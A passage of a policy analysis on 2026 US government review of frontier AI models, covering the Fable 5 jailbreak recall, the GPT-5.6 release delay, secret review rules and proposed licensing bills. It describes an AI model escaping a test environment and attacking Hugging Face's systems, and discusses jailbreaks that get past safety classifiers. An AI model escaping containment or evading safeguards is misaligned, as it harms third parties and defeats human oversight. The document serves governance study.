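These results suggest that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. They are less informative about the jailbreak itself, because a trick that works on easy vulnerabilities might also work on hard ones. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the restricted version. Anthropic denies that the technique exposed any such abilities. Amazon told Fox that it does not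 share details of its talks with governments, so outsiders cannot tell who is right about the most important fact in the case.

The Center for AI Safety, a research group, points out that Anthropic had considered the version with fewer safeguards too dangerous for the public. If people could easily get round the safeguards on Fable 5, the government had good reason to worry. Anthropic replied that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and warned that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers (Fortune, 2026). Both points are fair, and the government still has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall.

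Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they unlock, how little effort they take to use, and how easily someone could discover them. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria according to Anthropic's account, but high according to the account in Fox Business.

#### Who refused what?

A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls. Sacks, who had opposed the May draft, now defended the government's intervention. He wrote in a post that officials had warned Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*).

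A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call included no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. The two sides may therefore be describing the same conversation, in which Anthropic refused to withdraw the model and wanted to see the evidence before fixing it.

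The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reports an anonymous source's claim that officials imposed the controls partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5. If the claim is true, a better filter on Fable 5 would not have solved the problem.

#### What the fix achieved

Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for signs of misuse. As a safety margin, it had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got past them would usually get only low-risk help. After the recall, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

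A 99% block rate offers less protection against attackers who can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But Anthropic says the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. It also looks for patterns of misuse, which may catch people who try repeatedly.

Another reason the fix may have made little difference to security is that Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the weaker models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported how often the new classifier stops the technique but not how many harmless requests it blocks, so readers can't weigh its benefits against its drawbacks.

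According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the old ones, the recall is harder to justify. But CAISI has not published its assessment, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in its safeguards being judged strong.

#### What a recall can and cannot tell us about review

Because the government acted after the launch, the case is little evidence of whether review before release can stop a dangerous model, though it may show how such review can fail. Anthropic told Axios that the government had explicitly approved the deployment of Fable 5, and Fox Business's sources said officials had told the company that this launch would be the first test of the new order. If the government did approve the deployment, the approval lasted three days. Officials may have missed a weakness they should have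 found, or overreacted to a minor one. Or perhaps nobody could have found the jailbreak until many more people were using the model.

This was, in effect, a very fast recall. The warning reached the government two days after the launch, and the model was offline a day later. But export controls were a crude tool, because they restrict who may use a technology. Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. California's regulator had better tools when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways but let them keep driving in cities.

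### GPT-5.6: a delay that officially never happened

OpenAI had been showing the government GPT-5.6 for about a month before its launch, according to Axios's *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, then asked the company to limit the release to a small set of partners. Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Axios's source said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

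OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI had told the government about their participation. On 25 June, however, Altman had written in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

OpenAI's own tests had not put the model in the company's highest cyber risk category. Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not assembled a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing time on an A100, an older chip, to run an automated search for jailbreaks. The company objected to making this kind of preview the norm because it kept the best tools from "cyber defenders", among others. The order was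 supposed to help defenders, but only those on the list of partners benefited.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* also reports the White House's denial. An official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

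The denial is legally accurate, because the order creates no duty to wait, and OpenAI described its own conduct as cooperation. But OpenAI had seen the government take its main rival's model off the market two weeks earlier, so a request from the same government was hard to refuse, even without a threat. Ireland's data protection regulator obtained its delays from Facebook, Google and Meta in much the same way, with formal powers it could fall back on.

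The White House's position also means that if officials never make a decision, a developer has nothing to appeal. By its terms, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks, but did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026). They may have closed serious holes in the safeguards, or they may have been minor adjustments to the launch plan. Altman also called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), but his praise is weak evidence because he will need the same officials' goodwill for the next model. The delay due to the review is easier to estimate. It was at most 13 days, and probably less, since OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release anyway.

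### A seven-page secret

Officials reviewed GPT-5.6 before they had finished writing the framework for such reviews. The White House said it had met its 1 August deadline, but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that has campaigned against the concentration of power in the presidency, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Its account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress or the public.

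On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold everything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of documents that accompanied this refusal:

| Records | Pages | Date | Reasons the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; cybersecurity information law; confidential advice |
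| Draft executive order, which discusses legal authority | 7 | 24 May | Confidential advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about which partners may have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; cybersecurity information law; companies' commercial secrets |

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these reasons by early November.

Even without the documents, the list shows that the 28 messages identify partners the government had cleared for access to a covered model before its release. This supports Altman's description of customer-by-customer approval. It does not directly contradict the White House, which denied only that companies needed permission for a release, but it makes that denial look rather technical. The first message is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were evidently treating at least one model as covered before they had settled the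 rules.

#### Does secrecy favour large firms?

The White House showed the framework to some companies in August. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories.

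This is plausible, because a company that doesn't know roughly where the threshold lies can't easily plan its tests and launch date, and may learn only at the end of an expensive training run that its model is covered. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned of this problem in June, and added that foreign developers may hesitate to hand a model to an American intelligence agency. Developers of open-weight models have the most reason to want clear rules, because they cannot recall a release.

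But few small developers train models nearly as capable as Mythos, so the threshold may not affect many of them yet. The two companies that visibly lost time in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, are among the largest AI developers. The report of the private preview shows unequal treatment, but nobody has yet shown that this changed who won customers.

The choice of trusted partners may distort competition more. A bank or software company with early access to a model can repair its own systems and learn to use the model before its competitors can. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, writes that there are roughly 100 approved organisations and no published criteria for joining them, and calls this an industrial policy without accountability.

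### Later releases and the dispute with Britain

The messages about partners continue until 17 September, ten weeks after GPT-5.6 became generally available. Some may concern Mythos 5, since Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to it in July. Others may concern newer models, because Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

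There seems to be no public account of how American officials handled GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's later Fable 5.2. After the GPT-5.6 talks, Altman predicted that the next review would go "much smoother", and perhaps it did. Companies and officials may also have learned to keep their disagreements private. Outsiders cannot tell from an uneventful launch whether officials tested the model thoroughly or barely looked at it.

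Britain's role became less certain in the same months. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its launch, although comparable American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the claim that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute. Anthropic did not explain why. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist in line with the Trump administration. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a government spokesperson as saying that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

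The American review may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to withhold a model. The company had lost its best models for almost three weeks over foreigners' access to them, and under the order the government helps choose who gets early access. But this is a guess, and one withheld model does not establish a policy. OpenAI did not follow Anthropic's example, and UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

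Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute that depends on voluntary access "has no teeth". The public would also lose information, because UK AISI still publishes detailed results and CAISI has stopped. An American company that leaves out UK AISI may therefore remove the only government test whose results outsiders can read.

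### What outsiders can and cannot learn

| Question | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Models with advanced hacking abilities | The threshold and the names of the covered models |
| How long can it take? | Up to 30 days before release to partners | When the 30 days begin, whether officials can extend them, and how long the partner stage may last |
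| What do reviewers find? | Companies' own accounts of two cases | The government's test results |
| What changes as a result? | One new classifier at Anthropic; unspecified changes at OpenAI | Whether the models became safer |
| Can a developer object? | The order creates no enforceable rights | Whether officials give written reasons or reconsider |

The public has a rough idea of d, the loss from delay in the first section's formula, for two models. It knows almost nothing about r, the share of dangerous models that reach the reviewer, or s, the share of those that the reviewer stops or fixes. The Congressional Research Service names several ways r could be low, such as a major developer declining to take part or officials defining covered models too narrowly, but outsiders can't check for either.

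Like the Irish delays, the two known cases are a poor sample, since they became public only because a model disappeared or a launch was postponed.

Officials could publish a good deal without helping attackers. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long given public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government kept its methods of assessment secret. Officials could likewise name the abilities that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. They could also publish how many models they reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended, which would be of very little use to a hacker. Outsiders could then see whether refusals or long delays were rare, though only test results could show whether the models became safer.

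### Is informal review worse than a statute?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, argues that this arrangement is worse than one set out in law. Under a statute, Congress would decide what counts as dangerous, how long officials may take and how a company can appeal. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market group, is quoted by Lennett as calling the order's voluntary status a "continuing fiction". Thierer fears that open-ended powers over model security will spread to other matters, including what models may write.

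The events of June support part of this criticism. Officials dealing with Anthropic spoke openly of trust and resentment, and one told Axios, "They screwed us." The Pentagon had already labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that a directive of 5 June told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. None of this proves that Commerce punished Anthropic for its politics. But without published criteria, neither a company nor officials can show whether it was treated worse than a rival.

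The main argument for acting informally is that it is faster. The government learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak on a Thursday and acted the next day. Congress could not have written a law in that time, and a regulator that had to consult the public first would have been almost as slow. Nguyen also argues that the government has no established method for evaluating systems like these and has to learn by working with the laboratories. A detailed law passed in June might have required the wrong tests for years.

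So far, informal review has also been faster than the statutory regimes. OpenAI waited 13 days for general release, while the FDA's target for deciding on an urgent drug is six months. Developers might well prefer the present system to a statutory review that guaranteed them an appeal but took half a year.

The need for speed justifies a power to act first in an emergency, but a statute can also grant that power, and the Commerce Department's export controls already had their own legal basis. The need for speed does not explain why officials still need to keep the general rules secret months later. The case for keeping the tests secret is stronger, because a published benchmark would show attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to pass. The seven pages may contain such details, but deadlines and a right to be given reasons hardly need to be classified.

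On balance, Cato's criticism was premature in June, when officials were improvising a response to a new kind of model, but it had become much stronger by the autumn. Several bills are before Congress, and how much a law would improve on the current review depends on its terms. For now, the review rests on an executive order, which a president can tighten or revoke at any time, as Trump revoked the 2023 order.

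## Proposals to license frontier AI, tested against the record

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would write the American review of frontier models into law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would create a true approval regime for advanced models. Researchers had proposed licensing such models in 2023, but most lawmakers then moved away from the idea.

### From licences to safety plans and back

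*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. It called for governments to set safety standards and require developers to register and report. It suggested that one way to enforce the standards was to require a licence to deploy a frontier model, and perhaps another to develop one. It reserved licences for the riskiest activities and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could impose a greater burden than the risk justified.

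*Certified Safe* (2024) turned the idea into a procedure modelled on the FAA's certification of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to train a model above a large computing threshold asks for permission to start. It describes the model, the timetable, the abilities it expects and its security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer proposes an experiment to test each one.
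3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a card that sets out how the developer may deploy it and what it must do afterwards.

Settling the tests before anyone knows the results makes it harder for either side to change the standard later. It might also shorten the wait for approval, as the FDA's written guidance did for makers of medical devices. But aviation is an awkward model to choose. *Certified Safe* supports the choice by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010. That figure leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia.

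Licensing was losing support by the time it had a detailed procedure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks instead of licensing. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that state bills had also shifted from liability towards transparency, partly because of the fight over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

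California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois have passed laws with the same main elements, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risks they find and document both. Developers don't need the European Commission's approval before releasing a model, though the Commission can investigate and restrict it later.

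These laws resemble impact assessments more than licences, because the developer judges its own model.

Events in 2026 revived the stricter idea. In July, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Senate leaders to let the government set binding standards and to require independent evaluation before both internal and public use.

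### What the 2026 proposals would do

| Proposal | Before release | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Way's vetting plan | A ruling on whether the model is safe to release | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | The vetting system, by failing the model | Think-tank memo from August |
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Private verifiers | The government | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
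| SAFE AI Act | Tests against government standards, also before internal use | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | No approval and no binding federal safety standards | Private verifiers | The commerce secretary | Introduced in July, since revised |

Sexton wrote the first of these plans for Third Way, a centre-left think tank. A model that failed the review could not be sold, but any decision to block one would be temporary and as reversible as possible. Sexton supports the plan by arguing that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Cars are a poor example, because American manufacturers certify their own.

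The comparison of the three bills comes mainly from *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes MONITOR as in effect writing the Trump administration's present approach into law. In September, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law to make them compulsory (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). His office announced MONITOR on 3 December (Targeted News Service).

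Of these proposals, the SAFE AI Act would regulate developers' internal work most closely. CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' abilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Models can improve substantially in less time than that. GPT-5.6 could not break into the British institute's hardest test network, but GPT-6.2 Astra, generally released only about four months later, could. A new regulator would need much of the 18 months to hire staff and write standards, so the government would have to rely on emergency orders in the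 meantime.

Republican and Democratic sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, put most duties on the largest developers, which would have to publish safety frameworks, undergo yearly audits and hire a licensed private verifier for continuous assessment. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend the model. Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democrat, has since revised it so that it no longer overrides stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the original Republican sponsor, has not formally signed on to the new version.

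Sexton mainly criticizes the July text for not requiring anyone to decide, before a model's release, whether to block it. In that respect, FRONTIER is closer to ordinary safety inspection than to drug approval.

None of these bills is law. Sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, because any bill not passed before this one ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. The details may also change in bargaining. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and a ban on state AI laws.

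### Carpenter and Ezell's doubts

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would work for frontier AI. The first problem they raise is how to define the product. The FDA approves a particular chemical at a particular dose for a particular disease. A reviewer of AI might examine the trained weights, the chatbot built on them, or an agent that can also use a browser and run code. The same weights may be harmless in one form and dangerous in another. Approving only the weights would miss the dangers that tools add, but approving every combination would mean reviewing thousands of applications.

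They also point to deep uncertainty about harm, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. A drug company does not know how many patients will suffer liver damage, but it knows how to find out. With a new AI model, nobody can be sure that the list of possible harms is complete, so nobody can put a reliable probability on each. This is a serious problem for the methods described earlier, because calculating the best standard for cancer drugs requires a figure for the harm of a false approval, and for a frontier model that figure would be mostly a guess.

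A bad drug mainly injures the people who take it, while a model can help one user attack millions of people who never used it. Stolen or downloaded weights can also be used in places where the regulator has no power. Responsibility may be divided among companies, with one training a model, another adapting it and a third selling the result. Licensing the first company gives the regulator little control over the other two.

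Carpenter and Ezell argue against copying drug approval mechanically, but they leave open the possibility that approval could work. It could still make developers produce evidence and give them a reason to be honest, as it does for drug companies. Their definition also allows a regulator to control steps other than public release, such as a training run. But they think approval would first need better testing methods, and that governments should learn from milder forms of AI regulation before relying on it.

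Supporters of licensing can reply that legal requirements drive improvements in testing methods. The FDA's history partly supports both sides. The 1962 law forced companies to run controlled trials, but by then the FDA already had 24 years of experience reviewing drugs for safety.

A regulator could also require tests for several years before it gains the power to veto deployment. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have set up a compulsory federal testing programme, largely to give Congress evidence for later rules. The research on heart stents supports this sequence, since doctors benefited from the required trials even where the stents were already on sale.

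### Which models must come forward

*Certified Safe* and the July version of FRONTIER both start from the amount of computation used in training, and FRONTIER set its threshold at more than 10^26 operations. Sexton wants to combine training volume with capability. *Certified Safe* says a computing threshold could catch too many safe models, but the merger record suggests that missing small, dangerous ones is at least as serious a problem.

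A sensible compromise would use computation only to decide who must notify the government, and a capability test to decide who needs approval. The government would have to be able to run that test itself, or developers would end up deciding for themselves whether they need approval.

FRONTIER's July text also sorted developers by size, so only about five companies would have had to hire a permanent verifier. This would have spared small firms, but the text required someone to alert the commerce secretary only if a verifier raised a warning. A smaller developer's incident reports would have gone to a lower-ranking official who had no duty to pass them on.

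The proposals differ more sharply on internal deployment. MONITOR requires approval before release, so a company could keep using an unapproved model in its own research. The SAFE draft requires tests before internal use as well. The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument for SAFE's approach, since the model caused damage without being publicly released.

It is hard to decide when internal use begins. Engineers try out unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and fully testing each one would be impossible. *Certified Safe* addresses part of this problem through its permission to train, but it still lists unsanctioned internal use first among its implementation challenges. Evaluators who already work inside the company would be more likely to notice when an experiment turns into everyday use.

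Publishing a model's weights needs stricter initial approval than running the model on the developer's servers. Sexton wants decisions to be reversible where possible, and a developer cannot recall published weights. A regulator could therefore license a developer to offer a model as a service for some months before deciding whether the developer may publish the weights.

### Who tests, and what a model must prove

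SAFE's government evaluators would at least have reliable access to models, which the British institute lacked when Anthropic withheld one from it. But CAISI's current budget could pay for about 43 technical employees, which is only eight or nine for each of five companies.

The other two bills rely on private verifiers. *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the July bill from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, includes an argument by Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes such verifiers, that they can adapt faster than fixed rules. Speed is a real advantage, but a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier has the same power over it that medical device makers had over their certifiers. Under FRONTIER's July text, Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers stayed independent. Those reports would reveal a problem, and any of the bills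 could reduce it by adopting the rules from the Indian experiment with pollution auditors.

A licensing law must also specify who loses if the evidence is unclear. Under MONITOR, the developer loses because it has no approval. Under FRONTIER's emergency power, the government loses because the secretary must make a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The July text defined such a risk as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The choice of who loses can matter more than the quality of the tests, as California's approval of Cruise showed.

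But putting the whole burden of proof on the developer is hard to justify for AI, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability far more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a regulator wanted 95% confidence that fewer than one misuse attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards, testers would need about 30,000 independent attempts with no successes, by the same arithmetic as for rare side effects. An automated system can make that many attempts, but real attackers learn from failure and share what works, so the result may not hold for long. Requiring proof that no jailbreak exists would stop every release, as Anthropic argued over Fable 5.

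A workable standard would have to be narrower. Regulators could test whether the model adds dangerous help beyond what people can already get. If it does, they could measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards and how quickly the developer detects and stops attempts to do so. This resembles Anthropic's proposal for scoring jailbreaks, so a government would need to set the scores itself.

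### Deadlines and what silence means

OpenAI has proposed a compulsory evaluation by CAISI before release. Under the proposal, however, CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that this rule would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed.

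Suppose developers submit 12 models a year and the reviewer can properly examine eight. If a model is approved by default when the reviewer doesn't respond, four models a year are released without a full review. If every model needs explicit approval, four join the queue each year. After three years 12 are waiting, and a new applicant would wait 18 months, by which time its model would be obsolete.

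Drugs that the FDA approved just before a target date seem to have had more safety problems, even after the agency's failure to respond in time stopped counting as approval. Hard deadlines are therefore risky without enough staff, whether or not missing one means automatic approval.

As a middle course, a missed deadline could trigger a limited release while the review continues, for example to vetted organisations through the developer's own servers. OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6 worked much like this, and Sexton's plan gives defenders of critical infrastructure first access. The company would still have some income, and the government would learn from real use. The criteria for choosing the organisations would need to be published, or officials would again be deciding which firms get a head start.

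### Updates after approval

A licence for one fixed version would be outdated within weeks, as the Chinese registrations appear to be. *Certified Safe* attaches ongoing duties to its deployment card, FRONTIER has verifiers assess the largest developers continuously, and Sexton wants evaluation to continue after release.

Continuous contact is better than a single inspection, but someone still has to decide which changes need new approval. Approving planned changes in advance, as the FDA does for AI devices, could help with routine ones, such as making a model faster or adding a language. Giving a model new tools or letting it operate independently for longer should be treated separately, because either can make an unchanged model much more dangerous. A general model also needs a fixed set of dangerous-capability tests after every major update, whatever the update was meant to do. Changes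 can create hazards that nobody intended, as happened when Boeing's engineers extended MCAS to low speeds.

### Publication and appeal

The laws based on documents provide more transparency than the current federal review. SB 53 makes companies publish their frameworks. The federal framework was still secret in October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Sexton wants evaluations to be as transparent as practicable.

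A licensing body should publish the number of models that developers delayed, changed or withdrew during review, as well as the number it refused. As with the drafts submitted to the surveillance court, the count of models affected during review would be more useful than the count of refusals. The body should also briefly describe each change, leaving out details that would help attackers.

FRONTIER's July text had the most developed appeal rules. An emergency order would last 45 days at first and 90 once final, and the secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer would get a fast hearing at which the government had to prove its case; Anthropic had no comparable hearing in June. The secretary would also have to lift the order when the danger passed. SAFE's sponsors also promise due process, and civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs,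 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

### Would a licence have anything to measure?

The best objection to licensing frontier AI now is that there is no agreed safety test. Without one, a reviewer can only approve whatever the developer submits or refuse on instinct. *Certified Safe* largely concedes this. Its urgent recommendations are steps to take before approval could work well: improving testing, beginning to specify what makes a model ready for deployment, and getting better at detecting large training runs.

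Some harms are easier to test for than others. UK AISI could tell whether a model had broken into its test network by checking whether it had obtained the password. Nobody has an equally clear test for whether a model would deceive its developer when it matters. A licence limited to hacking and perhaps help with biological weapons would be far easier to administer than one that certified a model as "safe". But it would not cover the loss of human control, the danger that most worries many supporters of licensing.

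### Large companies and political favourites

Licensing could protect the biggest developers from competition. Anderljung and colleagues' proposal had several co-authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023. The concern is serious because many new firms entered the medical device market after the FDA relaxed its strictest review. A threshold that exempts small developers would address part of the concern, but a start-up that grows past it would still face rivals with years of experience in dealing with the regulator.

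Large developers may prefer a weak law to a licence, though. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describes a leaked draft that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim judges it much weaker than FRONTIER and says it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. If a licence mainly benefited established companies, Anthropic would probably have asked for one in its draft. Both forms of capture are possible, and a law can guard against them with compulsory fees, random assignment of verifiers and a ban on negotiating standards in private.

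A president could also use licences to punish a company or reward a friend. Sexton takes this risk of executive control seriously, but replies that the White House already has a veto in practice. That is a good reason to put limits in law, but not to add a veto without them. FRONTIER's July text would have set such limits by making its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. But the commerce secretary would have appointed the official running the system, with no fixed term and no Senate confirmation. Private verifiers offer only partial protection, because the secretary still makes the final decision.

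### Foreign competitors

Opponents also argue that licensing would hand the lead to China. That risk depends partly on the length of the delay. The review of GPT-5.6 postponed its general release by at most 13 days, which is unlikely to decide a contest between countries, but a year-long wait like the one for European medical devices might. Although Chinese developers have done well under compulsory registration, the SAFE draft's limits on the growth of capabilities would go much further than anything in the Chinese system.

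Sexton would apply vetting to any laboratory, American or foreign, that wants to release a frontier model in the United States. The government could enforce that against a foreign company with American customers and offices, but it could do little about model weights posted on a foreign website. A licence can therefore delay a dangerous ability and give defenders time, but only until an unlicensed developer has a comparable model.

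### Liability

Liability avoids the problem of designing tests, because a court looks at harm that has already happened. It also uses the developer's own knowledge, since a company that must pay for damage has a reason to look for dangers its regulator has never thought of.

Lawmakers have returned to liability after the retreat that followed SB 1047. The SAFE draft includes it, and a House Democrat has proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Liability suits a case like the attack on Hugging Face because the victim knew which company's model was responsible and that company could afford to pay. Medical device safety also seems to have improved once makers became easier to sue, mainly at large firms with assets to lose.

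Liability is a weaker deterrent when the damage exceeds what a developer can pay. Suppose a disaster does $1 trillion of damage, the developer can pay at most $200 billion before it goes bankrupt, and the victims have a 50% chance of proving that its model was to blame. The developer's expected payment is then $100 billion, a tenth of the harm, so it would spend far too little on prevention even if it acted rationally. Compulsory insurance would help with moderate accidents, but insurers cannot cover a $1 trillion loss either. Proof would also be difficult if an unknown attacker had used several models.

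### Audits and incident reports

An audit can examine a whole company, including its security and internal use of models, which a test of one product misses. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed FRONTIER partly for that reason. Audits may begin before any of the bills becomes law. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

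The value of an audit depends largely on the standard the auditors apply. If a company writes its own safety plan and no law sets a minimum, an auditor can confirm that the company followed the plan but can't fail the company for having a weak one. FRONTIER has this gap because it contains no binding federal safety standards. SAFE would let the government set them.

Incident reporting requires the least from a regulator and helps with problems that no reviewer foresaw. FRONTIER's July text gave developers 72 hours to report incidents, including several kinds in which nobody had been hurt, such as theft of a model's weights, deception of the developer by its own model, and loss of control. Reports of such near misses could supply some of the evidence that Carpenter and Ezell think approval lacks. But reporting rules need a usable definition of an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology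 notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, the definition of an incident serious enough to report was still not settled.

Regulators also need a second source to check companies' reports against, as the Cruise case showed. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack five days before OpenAI did. FRONTIER's July text gave the government no power to demand documents and did not protect employees who speak out. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that, after the incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models. Such rules would have addressed the escape itself, whereas reporting rules apply only after an incident.
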